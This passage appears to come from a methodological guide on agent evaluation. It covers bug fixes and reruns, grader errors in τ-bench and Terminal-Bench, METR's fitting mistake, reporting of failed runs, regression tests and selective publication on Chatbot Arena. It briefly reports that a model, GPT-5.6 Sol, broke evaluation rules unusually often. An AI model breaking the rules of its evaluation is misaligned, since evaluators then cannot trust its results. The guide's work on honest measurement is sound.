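Much agent evaluation is exploratory. Evaluators often have a new model for only a short time and do not know how it will behave. METR could hardly have planned for how rule-breaking would affect GPT-5.6 Sol's result, since no earlier public model had broken the rules so often. Strictly requiring complete plans in advance would either stop such work or produce plans that nobody follows.

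Gelman and Loken take this objection seriously, writing that preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their own projects because they learned so much from looking at the data. Where new data are easy to collect, they suggest exploring freely first and then repeating the study with fixed rules. They describe a team of psychologists who found a large and significant effect and repeated the experiment with a new sample before publishing. The team estimated that the second experiment had a 99% chance of detecting the effect, but it found no significant effect (p = 0.59).

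This two-step approach suits agent evaluations well, because rerunning an agent is far easier than recruiting new people for a psychology study. *GameEngineBench* followed it by discarding the preliminary runs and starting again with frozen tests. Time still limits the approach for long tasks. A full time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and a second round would delay results that people may need before a model's release.

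An evaluator who lacks the resources for a second round can label the findings exploratory, which Simmons and colleagues regard as acceptable if the report discloses the choices behind them. An observation such as "This agent seems to fail when the logs are long" is useful even if nobody planned to look for it, and exploratory work can support it with few formalities. A ranking such as "Agent A is better than agent B" is a stronger claim, and readers will treat it as a test result even if it is labeled exploratory, so it needs rules that the evaluator fixed beforehand or new runs to confirm it.

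Even in an exploratory evaluation, evaluators can decide in advance which runs to do, how to treat timeouts, refusals and infrastructure errors, and how many retries to allow, because these choices don't depend on what the model does. They can also plan responses to some surprises without knowing whether they will occur, and Willroth and Atherton recommend decision trees for this. For example, an evaluator might write that if more than 5% of all runs exceed their memory limit, every agent will start again with twice the memory. For everything else, the plan can include a default rule that an unforeseen kind of run keeps the grade it received under the original rules, and the report gives a second score that treats it differently.

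## Fixing a bug and rerunning every affected condition

A default rule for unforeseen runs helps only when the evaluation works. If a tool gave agents wrong data or the grader rejected correct work, the evaluator has to fix the bug and replace the affected results. The steps are much the same for any bug, so the evaluator can include them in the plan before finding one.

### The procedure

1. **Stop and save.** Stop the runs in progress and copy the code, settings, logs and final states before changing anything. A hasty repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.
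2. **Describe the bug.** Record what the code did, what it should have done, since when, and how the bug came to light. A bug that someone found while reading one agent's failures may have affected agents whose runs nobody read.
3. **Trace the affected runs.** List every run that passed through the faulty code, in every condition, whether it succeeded or failed.
4. **Choose the remedy.** Recalculate, regrade or rerun, depending on which part was faulty.
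5. **Test the repair.** Try it on cases with a known right answer.
6. **Apply the remedy to every affected condition.** Include the baselines and the conditions with good scores.
7. **Keep everything else the same.** This covers the model version, limits, retry rule and number of runs. If the time limit doubles along with the repair, nobody can tell which of the two raised the score.
8. **Keep the old runs.** Mark them as replaced.
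9. **Publish the scores before and after.** Add an entry to the table of deviations.

### Recalculate, regrade or rerun

| Faulty part | What the evaluator can still use | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, such as the formula for the score | Runs and grades | Recalculate from the stored grades |
| Grader | Runs | Regrade the stored runs |
| Prompt, tool, environment or limit | Old runs only as a record of the bug | Rerun the agent |

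A rerun is necessary if the fault could have changed what the agent did. A wrong test that runs only after the agent has stopped cannot have affected its actions. But if the agent could run the same test during the task and read its output, it may have spent an hour trying to meet a wrong requirement, and regrading would not correct for that.

The same error can require rescoring in one condition and a rerun in another. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) asked language models questions about Australian clinical rules, once without help and once with the text of the relevant rule. The answer key for a question on acute rheumatic fever turned out not to match the current guideline. Epstein rescored the stored answers given without help, because nothing in that prompt was wrong. The answers given with the rule text now count as unmeasured, presumably because the models had read the outdated rule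 and only a rerun could replace those answers.

Regrading takes little compute and can change results greatly. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, studied τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers and the grader compares the agent's final database with the one a reference solution produces. The grader resets the database and applies the reference solution, but never restores the agent's version. Chen's harness scored each run again after the session had ended, when the database already held the reference solution, so almost every run passed. When Chen replayed the stored tool calls of all 4,320 runs on a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 points across agents, and a different agent ranked first.

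A regrade can also recover results that the grader missed. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) re-examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents on several benchmarks. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, HAL's general-purpose harness scored 13 points lower across nine models than a harness built for the benchmark. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in certain ways, which happened in 98% of runs with the specialised harness but 51% with the general one. HAL stored the ungraded runs as failures. Liu graded them from the recorded actions, which raised the general harness from 30% to 43% and closed the gap. Some of this gain is not evidence of skill, because an agent can pass some of these tasks by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the general harness rose only from 28% to 33%.

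Regrading can introduce new errors. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the regrading command uses the agent's name to decide how to rebuild the environment. It did not recognise the agent names in four files, so it left out tools that the recorded runs had used. The scores in those files fell by 59 to 82 points, and the command reported no error.

Running the repaired grader on a few cases with known answers can catch such problems. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) does this for a bug in τ²-bench's banking tasks that could make a correct run fail because of an extra, harmless lookup.

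| Test case | Old grader | Repaired grader |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution plus an extra account lookup | Fail | Pass |
| Required account not opened | Fail | Fail |
| Unrequested account opened | Fail | Fail |

The first row shows that the repair works, and the other two show that the grader has not simply become lenient. According to Liu, the release with this repair reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings on the banking leaderboard and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

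If an evaluation has several faults, the evaluator should measure the effect of each correction alone and then of all of them together. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) did this for a benchmark in which agents build 203 data tables. With the same agent and model, 46 tables were originally graded correct. A better grading script added 15, and removing columns with unreliable reference answers added 4. Both corrections together added 20, one more than the sum of the two, because at least one table needed both.

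### Rerunning only the condition that disappoints

If an evaluator finds a bug and gives in to the temptation to rerun only the agent whose score seems too low, the comparison will be biased even if the bug didn't affect any scores.

Suppose an evaluator compares its own agent with a rival's. Both have a true success rate of 50%, and each is run 100 times, which gives each measured score a standard error of 5 points. The evaluator keeps the scores if its own agent leads, but if its agent trails, it blames a bug, reruns only that agent and publishes the new score.

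Let X be the first score of the evaluator's agent, Y the rival's score and X′ the score from the rerun. The published score is X if X is higher than Y, and X′ otherwise. Since X′ averages 50 however the first round went, only the first scores that stand can shift the average:

bias = E[(X − 50) × 1(X > Y)]

Here 1(X > Y) equals 1 if the evaluator's agent leads and 0 if it trails. The next step is to split X − 50 into half of the agent's lead and half of the luck that both agents had together:

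X − 50 = ½(X − Y) + ½(X + Y − 100)

If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the second part is unrelated to who leads. It averages zero, so it drops out. The lead, X − Y, has a standard deviation of 5√2. For a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s, counting negative values as zero gives an average of s/√(2π). Therefore:

bias = ½ × 5√2 / √(2π) = 5 / (2√π) ≈ 1.4 points

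The same reasoning gives the results of other policies:

| What the evaluator reruns | Own agent's average | Rival's average | Chance that own agent leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Own agent, if it trails | 51.4% | 50.0% | 67% |
| Both agents, if own agent trails | 51.4% | 48.6% | 75% |
| Both agents, whoever leads | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% |

Rerunning both agents is fair in the evaluations where the rerun takes place, since both published scores are then new. The bias in the third row comes from the other evaluations, in which the evaluator's agent led by luck and nobody looked for a bug. Rerunning every affected condition therefore doesn't remove the bias when an evaluator looks for bugs only after their own agent loses.

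*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes physicists who look for bugs when their result disagrees with accepted theory, find some, and stop as soon as the result agrees. They should stop when they believe they have dealt with every substantial bias, whatever the result. One remedy is blind analysis, in which researchers debug their work before they can see the real results. According to an essay on the method quoted in The Stanford Daily, researchers should agree beforehand to "publish whatever the result turns out to be".

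Evaluators of agents can do something similar by hiding the agents' names and scores from whoever finds and fixes the bug. This works less well if that person can tell from the logs which model wrote them. A simpler safeguard is to decide in advance how much to check, for example by committing to read 20 runs per condition before anyone calculates a score.

### A bug in a shared search tool

In an invented example, four agents, J, K, L and M, each attempt 100 tasks twice. J, K and L have a tool that searches a project's files, while M searches with its own commands. L does badly, and while reading its failed runs the evaluator notices that the tool returns only the first 20 matches, with no notice that there are more.

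According to the logs, the tool cut off its results in some runs of all three agents that had it. Those agents acted on incomplete lists, so the evaluator repairs the tool and reruns all four agents with the same models and limits.

| Agent | Runs that used the tool | Runs with missing matches | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 160 | 48 | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| K | 150 | 20 | 55.0% | 56.0% |
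| L | 120 | 60 | 47.0% | 57.0% |
| M | 0 | 0 | 52.0% | 51.0% |

M serves as a check because the repair cannot have affected it, so its score should change only by chance. With 200 runs in each round, the standard error of the change is at most about 5 points, and M's score moved by 1 point. If M had gained 15 points, the evaluator would suspect that something else had changed, such as the model behind the API. The check could easily miss a shift of 5 points.

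L's 10-point gain is probably real, but J's gain of 4.5 points and K's of 1 could be chance. The new scores don't show which agent is best, because L leads K by only one point. If the evaluator had rerun L alone, L would have led J by 7 points instead of 2.5, mostly because J would have kept the score it got with the broken tool. The evaluator should use the new scores as the headline results for all four agents, including M, so that every score comes from the same week and the same code.

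Repeating only the 128 runs with missing matches would be cheaper, but it can bias the scores. Suppose that on one task an agent searches in half of its attempts, mostly when the attempt is going badly. With a working tool, it succeeds in 40% of those attempts and 80% of the others, or 60% overall. If the evaluator keeps the attempts without a search and replaces the rest with new ones, the expected score is 70%. The kept half succeeds 80% of the time and the new half 60%, because some new attempts may not need a search. Repeating crashed runs causes the same problem.

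The evaluator can safely save money by keeping the old runs on tasks where the bug could not occur, such as projects with fewer than 20 lines of text to match. If the harness saved copies of the agent's work along the way, the evaluator can also restart each affected run from just before the first faulty search.

### From Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated checks and attempts to cheat its tests before its release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues combined these reports with stored runs and reviews by AI agents, and human maintainers decided on each repair. They changed 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as version 2.1 in May 2026. Some of the 28 had more than one fault. In 16, the instruction did not match the tests. In 12, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as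 a software package or a website, and 8 had problems with their environment or resources.

The researchers then ran 19 agents on both versions. This took more runs than comparing new scores with old leaderboard entries, but those entries may come from other settings or older versions of a harness. Most agents scored higher on the repaired benchmark. According to the release note from Terminal-Bench (2026), the largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. That agent also rose three places, the largest change in rank. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 would mean an identical order. The broad order of the agents therefore stayed the same, but the order of agents with similar scores sometimes changed.

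A few tasks account for most of the movement. Average pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. Together, these changes are worth about 4 points on the whole benchmark for an average agent. Five tasks supply 63% of the total movement:

| Task | Pass rate in 2.0 | Pass rate in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
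| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |

On these tasks, agents had often produced valid solutions that the old tests rejected. Most of the drops elsewhere were 7 points or less and may be due to chance, though some repairs did make a task stricter. The 61 unchanged tasks serve the same purpose as agent M in the invented example, because any change in their scores comes from chance and other differences between the two rounds.

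The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, did slightly worse on version 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable does little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. This explains why the two agents gained little from the repairs, but their lower scores must come from stricter tests, chance or both. Repairs to other benchmarks have also moved scores in both directions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that after repairs to ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific programming, four of five listed results rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points and one fell by 1.9.

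In 11 of the 28 tasks, the repairs changed only the reference solution or the tests, which the agents never see, so regrading the stored final states could have been enough. The other 17 tasks needed new runs because their instructions, environments or resource limits had changed.

When a task's instruction and test disagree, the evaluator can change either one. Z.ai, which published an earlier repair of Terminal-Bench, changed the instructions to state what the tests check. Version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Changing the tests is usually better, because an instruction that spells out the test can give away part of the solution. Z.ai also adapted the tasks to Claude Code, and on five of them told the agent not to open images or PDFs with a particular tool. Version 2.1 has no harness-specific changes, so every agent gets the same task.

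### METR's regularization mistake

METR's correction of March 2026 concerned the analysis, so it needed no new runs. As described earlier, METR estimates an agent's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the h and β that make the observed results most likely, which means maximising the log-likelihood L(h, β). Its code instead maximised

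C × L(h, β) − β², with C = 10

The extra term is a form of regularization, which keeps fitted values small. Here it penalised steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too flat. On 3 March 2026, METR raised C to 100,000, which weights the results so heavily that the penalty has no practical effect.

The mistake made time horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. A strong model succeeds on most of METR's tasks, so the data mainly fix the upper part of its curve. If the curve is too flat, it takes longer to come down to 50%. A weak model fails most tasks, so the data mainly fix the lower part. Followed back towards shorter tasks, a flat curve climbs slowly and reaches 50% only at a very short task. A simplified example holds each model's success rate on one-hour tasks fixed and changes only the steepness:

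| Model | Success on one-hour tasks | Time horizon if β = 1 | Time horizon if β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 85% | 5.7 hours | 6.9 hours |
| Weak | 15% | 10.6 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The flat curves had also generally made 80% time horizons too short. METR recalculated the estimates for every model and published the old and new ones side by side. If it had corrected only the latest models, its chart of progress over time would have mixed two methods.

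METR then looked for other weaknesses in the analysis and found that debatable choices mattered more than the mistake had. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable alternative curves gave 50% time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. In one test, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This could only improve the model's record, yet its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve was no longer fitted to failures on easy tasks. METR reported such alternatives separately from the correction, which is right because the penalty was an error, while experts can disagree about the shape of the curve.

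### When a full rerun is impossible

By the time someone finds a bug, the provider may have withdrawn a model or the budget may be spent, so some conditions can't be rerun. If the bug was in the analysis or the grader, evaluators can reanalyze or regrade the stored runs. Otherwise the old score has to stay, clearly marked as not comparable with the new ones.

METR had to do this in January 2026, when it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, revised some of the old ones and moved to a different harness. *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. METR left out the others because they were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the harness, or had been far from the state of the art. It had run two models on the new tasks before they were withdrawn, though still with the old harness. Evaluators who know that a model is about to be withdrawn can also run it on the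 new tasks while it is still available.

For the long-term trend, METR combined new estimates with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and labelled the result a hybrid. The time horizon doubled about every 196 days with either set of estimates. Among models released since 2023, however, the doubling time was 165 days with the old estimates and 131 with the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses to separate the effect of the harness. Two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old harness.

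It is tempting to convert old scores with a formula instead. On Terminal-Bench, the line that best fits the 19 agents is

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

The line describes the average well, but Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above the line. Converting its old score would have underestimated its new one, so such a formula cannot replace a rerun for a single agent.

Running one old model on both versions at least shows how much the repair changes scores. The WorkBench team corrected its benchmark of office tasks two years after release. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the corrected one. Because the model was the same, the 8-point gain comes from fairer tasks, and a reader comparing a 2024 score with a 2026 score would mistake it for progress in the models. Styles and Miller therefore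 trust comparisons between models run on the corrected benchmark, although they also show GPT-4's original 2024 score beside the new results.

If the model is still available but the budget can't cover a full rerun, the evaluator can rerun a random sample of the affected tasks. Suppose a bug could have affected 30 of 100 tasks, and the budget covers running 15 of them twice each. The success rate on those 30 runs has a standard error of about 9 points. Because the affected tasks make up 30% of the benchmark, this adds about 2.7 points of uncertainty to the overall score. The evaluator has to draw the 15 tasks at random and use the same ones for every agent, because choosing the tasks that an agent failed would raise its score by luck alone.

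Adding a note beside the old score is the option that takes the least work. Liu reported the missing grades on HAL in September 2026, and the maintainers confirmed them within five weeks. They marked the general harness's scores as lower bounds that are not directly comparable with the specialised harness's scores. They also confirmed that the leaderboard had counted the cost of some model calls twice. This doubled the listed cost of some agents but not others, so readers cannot correct the error by halving every listed cost. As of early November, the published numbers had not changed.

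Sometimes the faults are too widespread for any of these remedies. After recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI audited it and openly withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. If that estimate is right, the best models, which had reached 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

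### Version numbers and change logs

After a correction, old and new scores both circulate, often in the same table. Readers can use a version number to see which ones are comparable. Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 evaluations for UK AISI's framework, gives each task a number and a letter, such as 3-A. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* explains that the number rises when a change could alter scores, for example a bug fix, a new prompt or different data. The letter changes when users have to start the evaluation differently but the scores stay comparable.

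In February 2026, the Inspect Evals version of MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, went from 3-A to 4-B, partly because of a longer time limit. If an older model was tested on version 3 and a newer one on version 4, a difference in their scores could reflect the time limit as well as ability. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives two ways to restore the comparison. The evaluator can rerun the older model on the new version or run the newer model on the old one. Only the second option is possible if the older model is no longer available, but it brings back any bug that the new version fixed.

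An agent evaluation depends on more than its task files. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, therefore defines each release by the exact versions of its tasks, code, websites and system images. A correction creates a new release and leaves the old one unchanged, so anyone can still reproduce an old score. τ²-bench shows results from its 1.x and 2.0 versions on separate tabs, with a warning that the two sets are not comparable.

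A change log adds the dates and reasons. In the log that METR keeps, a single sentence records the correction of 3 March, and readers have to look elsewhere for its size. HAL's page for *TAU-bench Airline* has an entry for 8 December 2025 that explains why an agent's results are gone, which is that its worked examples contained tasks from the test. Deleting the scores was reasonable, but a separate list of invalid results would help readers who had already quoted them. Epstein also records which models ran in each release and which releases are comparable. In the same style, a log for the invented evaluation of agents J to M might read:

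| Version | Date | Change | Remedy | Scores comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 May 2026 | First results for J, K and L | – | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 18 May 2026 | New agent M | None needed | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 15 June 2026 | Search tool returns all matches; scores moved by −1 to +10 points | Rerun of all four agents | No earlier version |

Readers who downloaded the old runs may never see a log of known errors on a website. Liu therefore recommends putting a machine-readable list in the dataset itself that identifies each error, the affected records and the rule for correcting them.

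## Publishing failures and regressions

Readers can use a list of known errors only if they can also see the runs it applies to. They need a table accounting for every planned run, the score under the main rule and under one alternative rule, the results for each task, and the logs. None of the 50 repositories that Masters and colleagues audited shows the number of failed runs beside its score, so evaluators usually have to build the table themselves.

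### An account of every planned run

A paper's table for the invented agents A and B would look like this, assuming the evaluator adopted the retry rule before the first run.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned runs** | **200** | **200** |
| Success | 103 | 111 |
| Wrong result | 52 | 77 |
| Timeout | 30 | 8 |
| Refusal | 10 | 4 |
| Crash caused by the agent | 4 | 0 |
| No result after two retries | 1 | 0 |
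| Attempts, including retries | 207 | 202 |
| Coverage | 99.5% | 100% |
| **Main score: successes / planned runs** | **51.5–52.0%** | **55.5%** |
| Alternative: successes / finished runs | 66.5% | 59.0% |

The six rows from "Success" to "No result after two retries" add up to 200 for each agent, so a reader can check that no run has disappeared. Beside the headline score, the paper would then say:

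Agent B succeeded in 55.5% of 200 planned runs and agent A in 51.5–52.0%. Agent A timed out more often (15%, compared with 4% for B). If only finished runs count, A leads 66.5% to 59.0%.

The alternative should be a rule that other evaluators use and that could change the conclusion. Reporting scores without retries, 50% and 55%, would add little because B would still be ahead. Some evaluation software excludes timeouts by default, so a reader may well see a score near 66% for agent A elsewhere and wonder why it differs.

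The sentence gives the two success rates without describing B as the better agent. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 5 points, which is larger than the gap.

The table above gives the same kind of account for agents that medical journals have long expected for clinical trials. The CONSORT guidelines for randomised trials call for a flow diagram that shows, for each treatment group, how many people were assigned to it, how many received the treatment and how many were analysed, with the reasons for any losses.

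### One row per attempt, and the logs behind it

The results for each task fit in a small file. Agents A and B made 409 attempts between them, so the file needs 409 rows, each listing the task, the agent, how the attempt ended, the grade, the time and the tokens used. Readers can then apply a different counting rule, leave out a faulty task or compare the agents task by task.

To apply a different grader without rerunning the agent, the reader also needs the agent's output. Masters and colleagues rescored stored submissions to MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions. The pass rate was 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. On stored runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

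Failed runs are often the most informative part of a log. In the published records of MAESTRO, a collection of runs by teams of agents, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens, compared with 11,586 for the median successful run. The original report did not include this comparison. Other researchers could use it as a starting point to test whether long discussions between agents cause failure. The comparison alone doesn't show this, because hard tasks may cause both the long discussions and the failures.

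Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) published a much larger release of this kind in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks and released the logs of all 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. They used a language model to search some of the logs for particular kinds of behaviour and checked a sample of its findings by hand. On three benchmarks, agents had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the failed tasks. These obstacles did not necessarily cause the failures, but a reader who saw only the scores would blame the agent for every failure.

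The same search uncovered the leaked test examples that led the leaderboard to withdraw one agent's results, though only after Kapoor and colleagues had paid for the runs. They also disclose that they left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected the evaluation to cost about $20,000. Without that explanation, readers might suspect that the model had done badly. Liu, too, was later able to find the leaderboard's ungraded runs, described in the previous section, only because the logs were public.

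### Twelve tasks gained and nine lost

An overall score can hide a regression. Suppose an evaluator runs the old and new versions of an agent once each on the same 100 tasks.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 60 | 9 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 19 |

The score rises from 69% to 72%. Announcing a 3-point gain would be accurate, but users would not learn that the new version failed nine tasks the old one had solved. Reporting the change as "12 gained, 9 lost" would include those failures without taking up more space.

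McNemar's test checks whether the net change could be due to chance. It ignores the 79 tasks on which the two versions agree. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 21 tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like 21 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 9, in either direction, is

p = 2 × P(at most 9 heads in 21 tosses) = 2 × 0.332 = 0.66

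The evaluator therefore has no good evidence that the new version is better or worse overall. With 21 changed tasks, the split would have to be at least 16 to 5 for p to fall below 0.05.

McNemar's test compares only the number of tasks gained with the number lost. A new version that gained 30 tasks and lost 30 would give p = 1, even if it could never solve any of the lost tasks again. To find out which losses are real, the evaluator has to know how often results change between runs of the same agent.

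Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between repeated runs, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is), and ran each of the 12 conditions ten times on all 500 tasks. Within a condition, the best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation.

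These figures give a rough idea of how many task results change by chance. If the agent passes task i with probability pᵢ and the results are independent, the number of passes in one round of the benchmark has variance Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks is 7.5 tasks, so the variance is 7.5², or about 56. Two runs on the same task give different results with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so two rounds with an unchanged agent should give different results on about 112 of the 500 tasks, or 22%. On a benchmark of 100 similar tasks, that would be about 11 gains and 11 losses, so the 12 gains and 9 losses in the example are close to what we would expect from running the old version twice.

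A small difference in wording can change whether a run succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-32B the same repair task twice at a temperature of zero. Its first 93 tokens were identical, but then the wording of its plan differed slightly, which led it to search a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. When it searched the single file, it put the new code in the wrong place and failed. It succeeded in the other run.

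### Repeating the lost tasks

The evaluator can now run both versions ten more times on each of the nine lost tasks. The original results must stay out of this comparison, because the evaluator chose the tasks for those results and they would make the old version look better than it is. The new runs might give:

| Lost tasks | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Task 17 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
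| Task 62 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The other seven | 41 of 70 | 43 of 70 |

Tasks 17 and 62 are real regressions. For task 17, Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates in small samples, gives p ≈ 0.0001, which is still convincing after allowing for the nine tasks tested. The other seven tasks, as a group, show no sign of a regression. With ten runs per version, the test can detect only large drops, since even a fall from 8 successes to 3 would give p = 0.07.

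The repeated runs show which tasks got worse, but they can't correct the overall score, because the evaluator repeated only tasks that the new version had failed. A better estimate of the score requires repeating the whole benchmark. If σ is the standard deviation of the score between rounds and δ is the change to detect, the number of rounds needed for each version is

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

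This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold. With σ = 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs 9 rounds per version to detect a change of 2 points and 36 to detect a change of 1. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, σ would be about 3.4 points, and an evaluator would need about 20 rounds per version to detect the 3-point gain in the example. Few evaluators can run that many rounds for every release, so they will often have to report in the release notes that a small change is within the noise.

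An average over many runs can hide a loss of reliability. A version that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50%, as does a version that solves every task half of the time. But over five runs, the first solves 50% of the tasks every time, and the second only about 3%. In the SWE-bench study, the model DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 34.4% of its runs with one harness. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five runs and 15.5% all five times. The last figure matters most to users who need the same job done every day.

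### Regressions that evaluators have published

The SWE-bench study also contains a clear regression. With the other harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero. Each average covers ten rounds, with a standard deviation of 1 point, so chance cannot explain the 11-point drop.

With the same harness, a larger model, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% at the recommended temperature and 63.8% at zero, which is no real difference. But someone who ran each setting only once could have found anything from a 4.4-point loss to a 4.8-point gain, depending on which two of the recorded rounds they got.

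Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort often did not improve accuracy. They compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and accuracy at the higher setting was equal or lower in 21 of them. Their abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the finding because the 21 include ties.

If extra reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 would occur about 40% of the time, even with no ties. The results are therefore good evidence that more reasoning did not reliably help these models, most of them from 2025, but weak evidence that it hurt their performance.

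Customers may first learn of a regression from an outside evaluator. Mercor's report on Fable 5 is a good example to follow because it gives the size of the drop and a likely cause. The invented agent's developer could write in a release note: "On tasks 17 and 62, successes fell from 20 of 20 runs to 1 of 20. We have not found the cause."

### Why the best of ten is too good

A table of planned runs can't help with an evaluation that nobody publishes. Suppose a company evaluates ten equally good versions of an agent once each and publishes only the highest score. Luck inflates that score, as it does when choosing the best of five harnesses on a development set. The highest score will exceed the true value unless all ten scores fall below it. If each score independently has an even chance of falling below the true value, the chance that all ten do is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

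The average size of the error depends on the number of versions N and the standard deviation σ of a single score. If the scores are normally distributed,

expected best score = true score + e(N) × σ

Here e(N) is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For N = 10 it is 1.54, so with the 1.5-point standard deviation from the SWE-bench study, the published score is 2.3 points too high on average.

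| Versions tried | e(N) | Average error if σ = 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 points |

With only 200 independent runs and a true score of 50%, the measured score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of ten such scores is on average 5.4 points too high, which is more than agent B's lead over agent A.

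Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the best one is also sensible product development. If τ is the standard deviation of their true scores, the part of the winner's score that comes from luck is

e(N) × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With ten versions and both standard deviations at 1.5 points, the winner appears 3.3 points better than the average version, but half of that lead is luck. Luck is greatest when τ is zero, so the figures in the table are upper limits. A reader who knows only N and σ can therefore work out how much to distrust a score. A company that wants to keep its rejected versions secret could at least publish how many there were.

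Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect. If two equally good models are tested on ten benchmarks with no ties, each will lead on an average of five. Each company can then publish a table of only the benchmarks on which its own model leads.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective publication concerns chat models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site, formerly called LMArena and now Arena, turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many unreleased models at the same time. Between January and March 2025, by their count, Meta tested 27, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. A company could then choose which model to release,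 and the ratings of the others stayed private.

To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it supports the case against selective publication, because a company that keeps the higher of two ratings exploits that noise. Intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of roughly 11, so the higher of two identical copies' ratings would be about 6 points too high on average.

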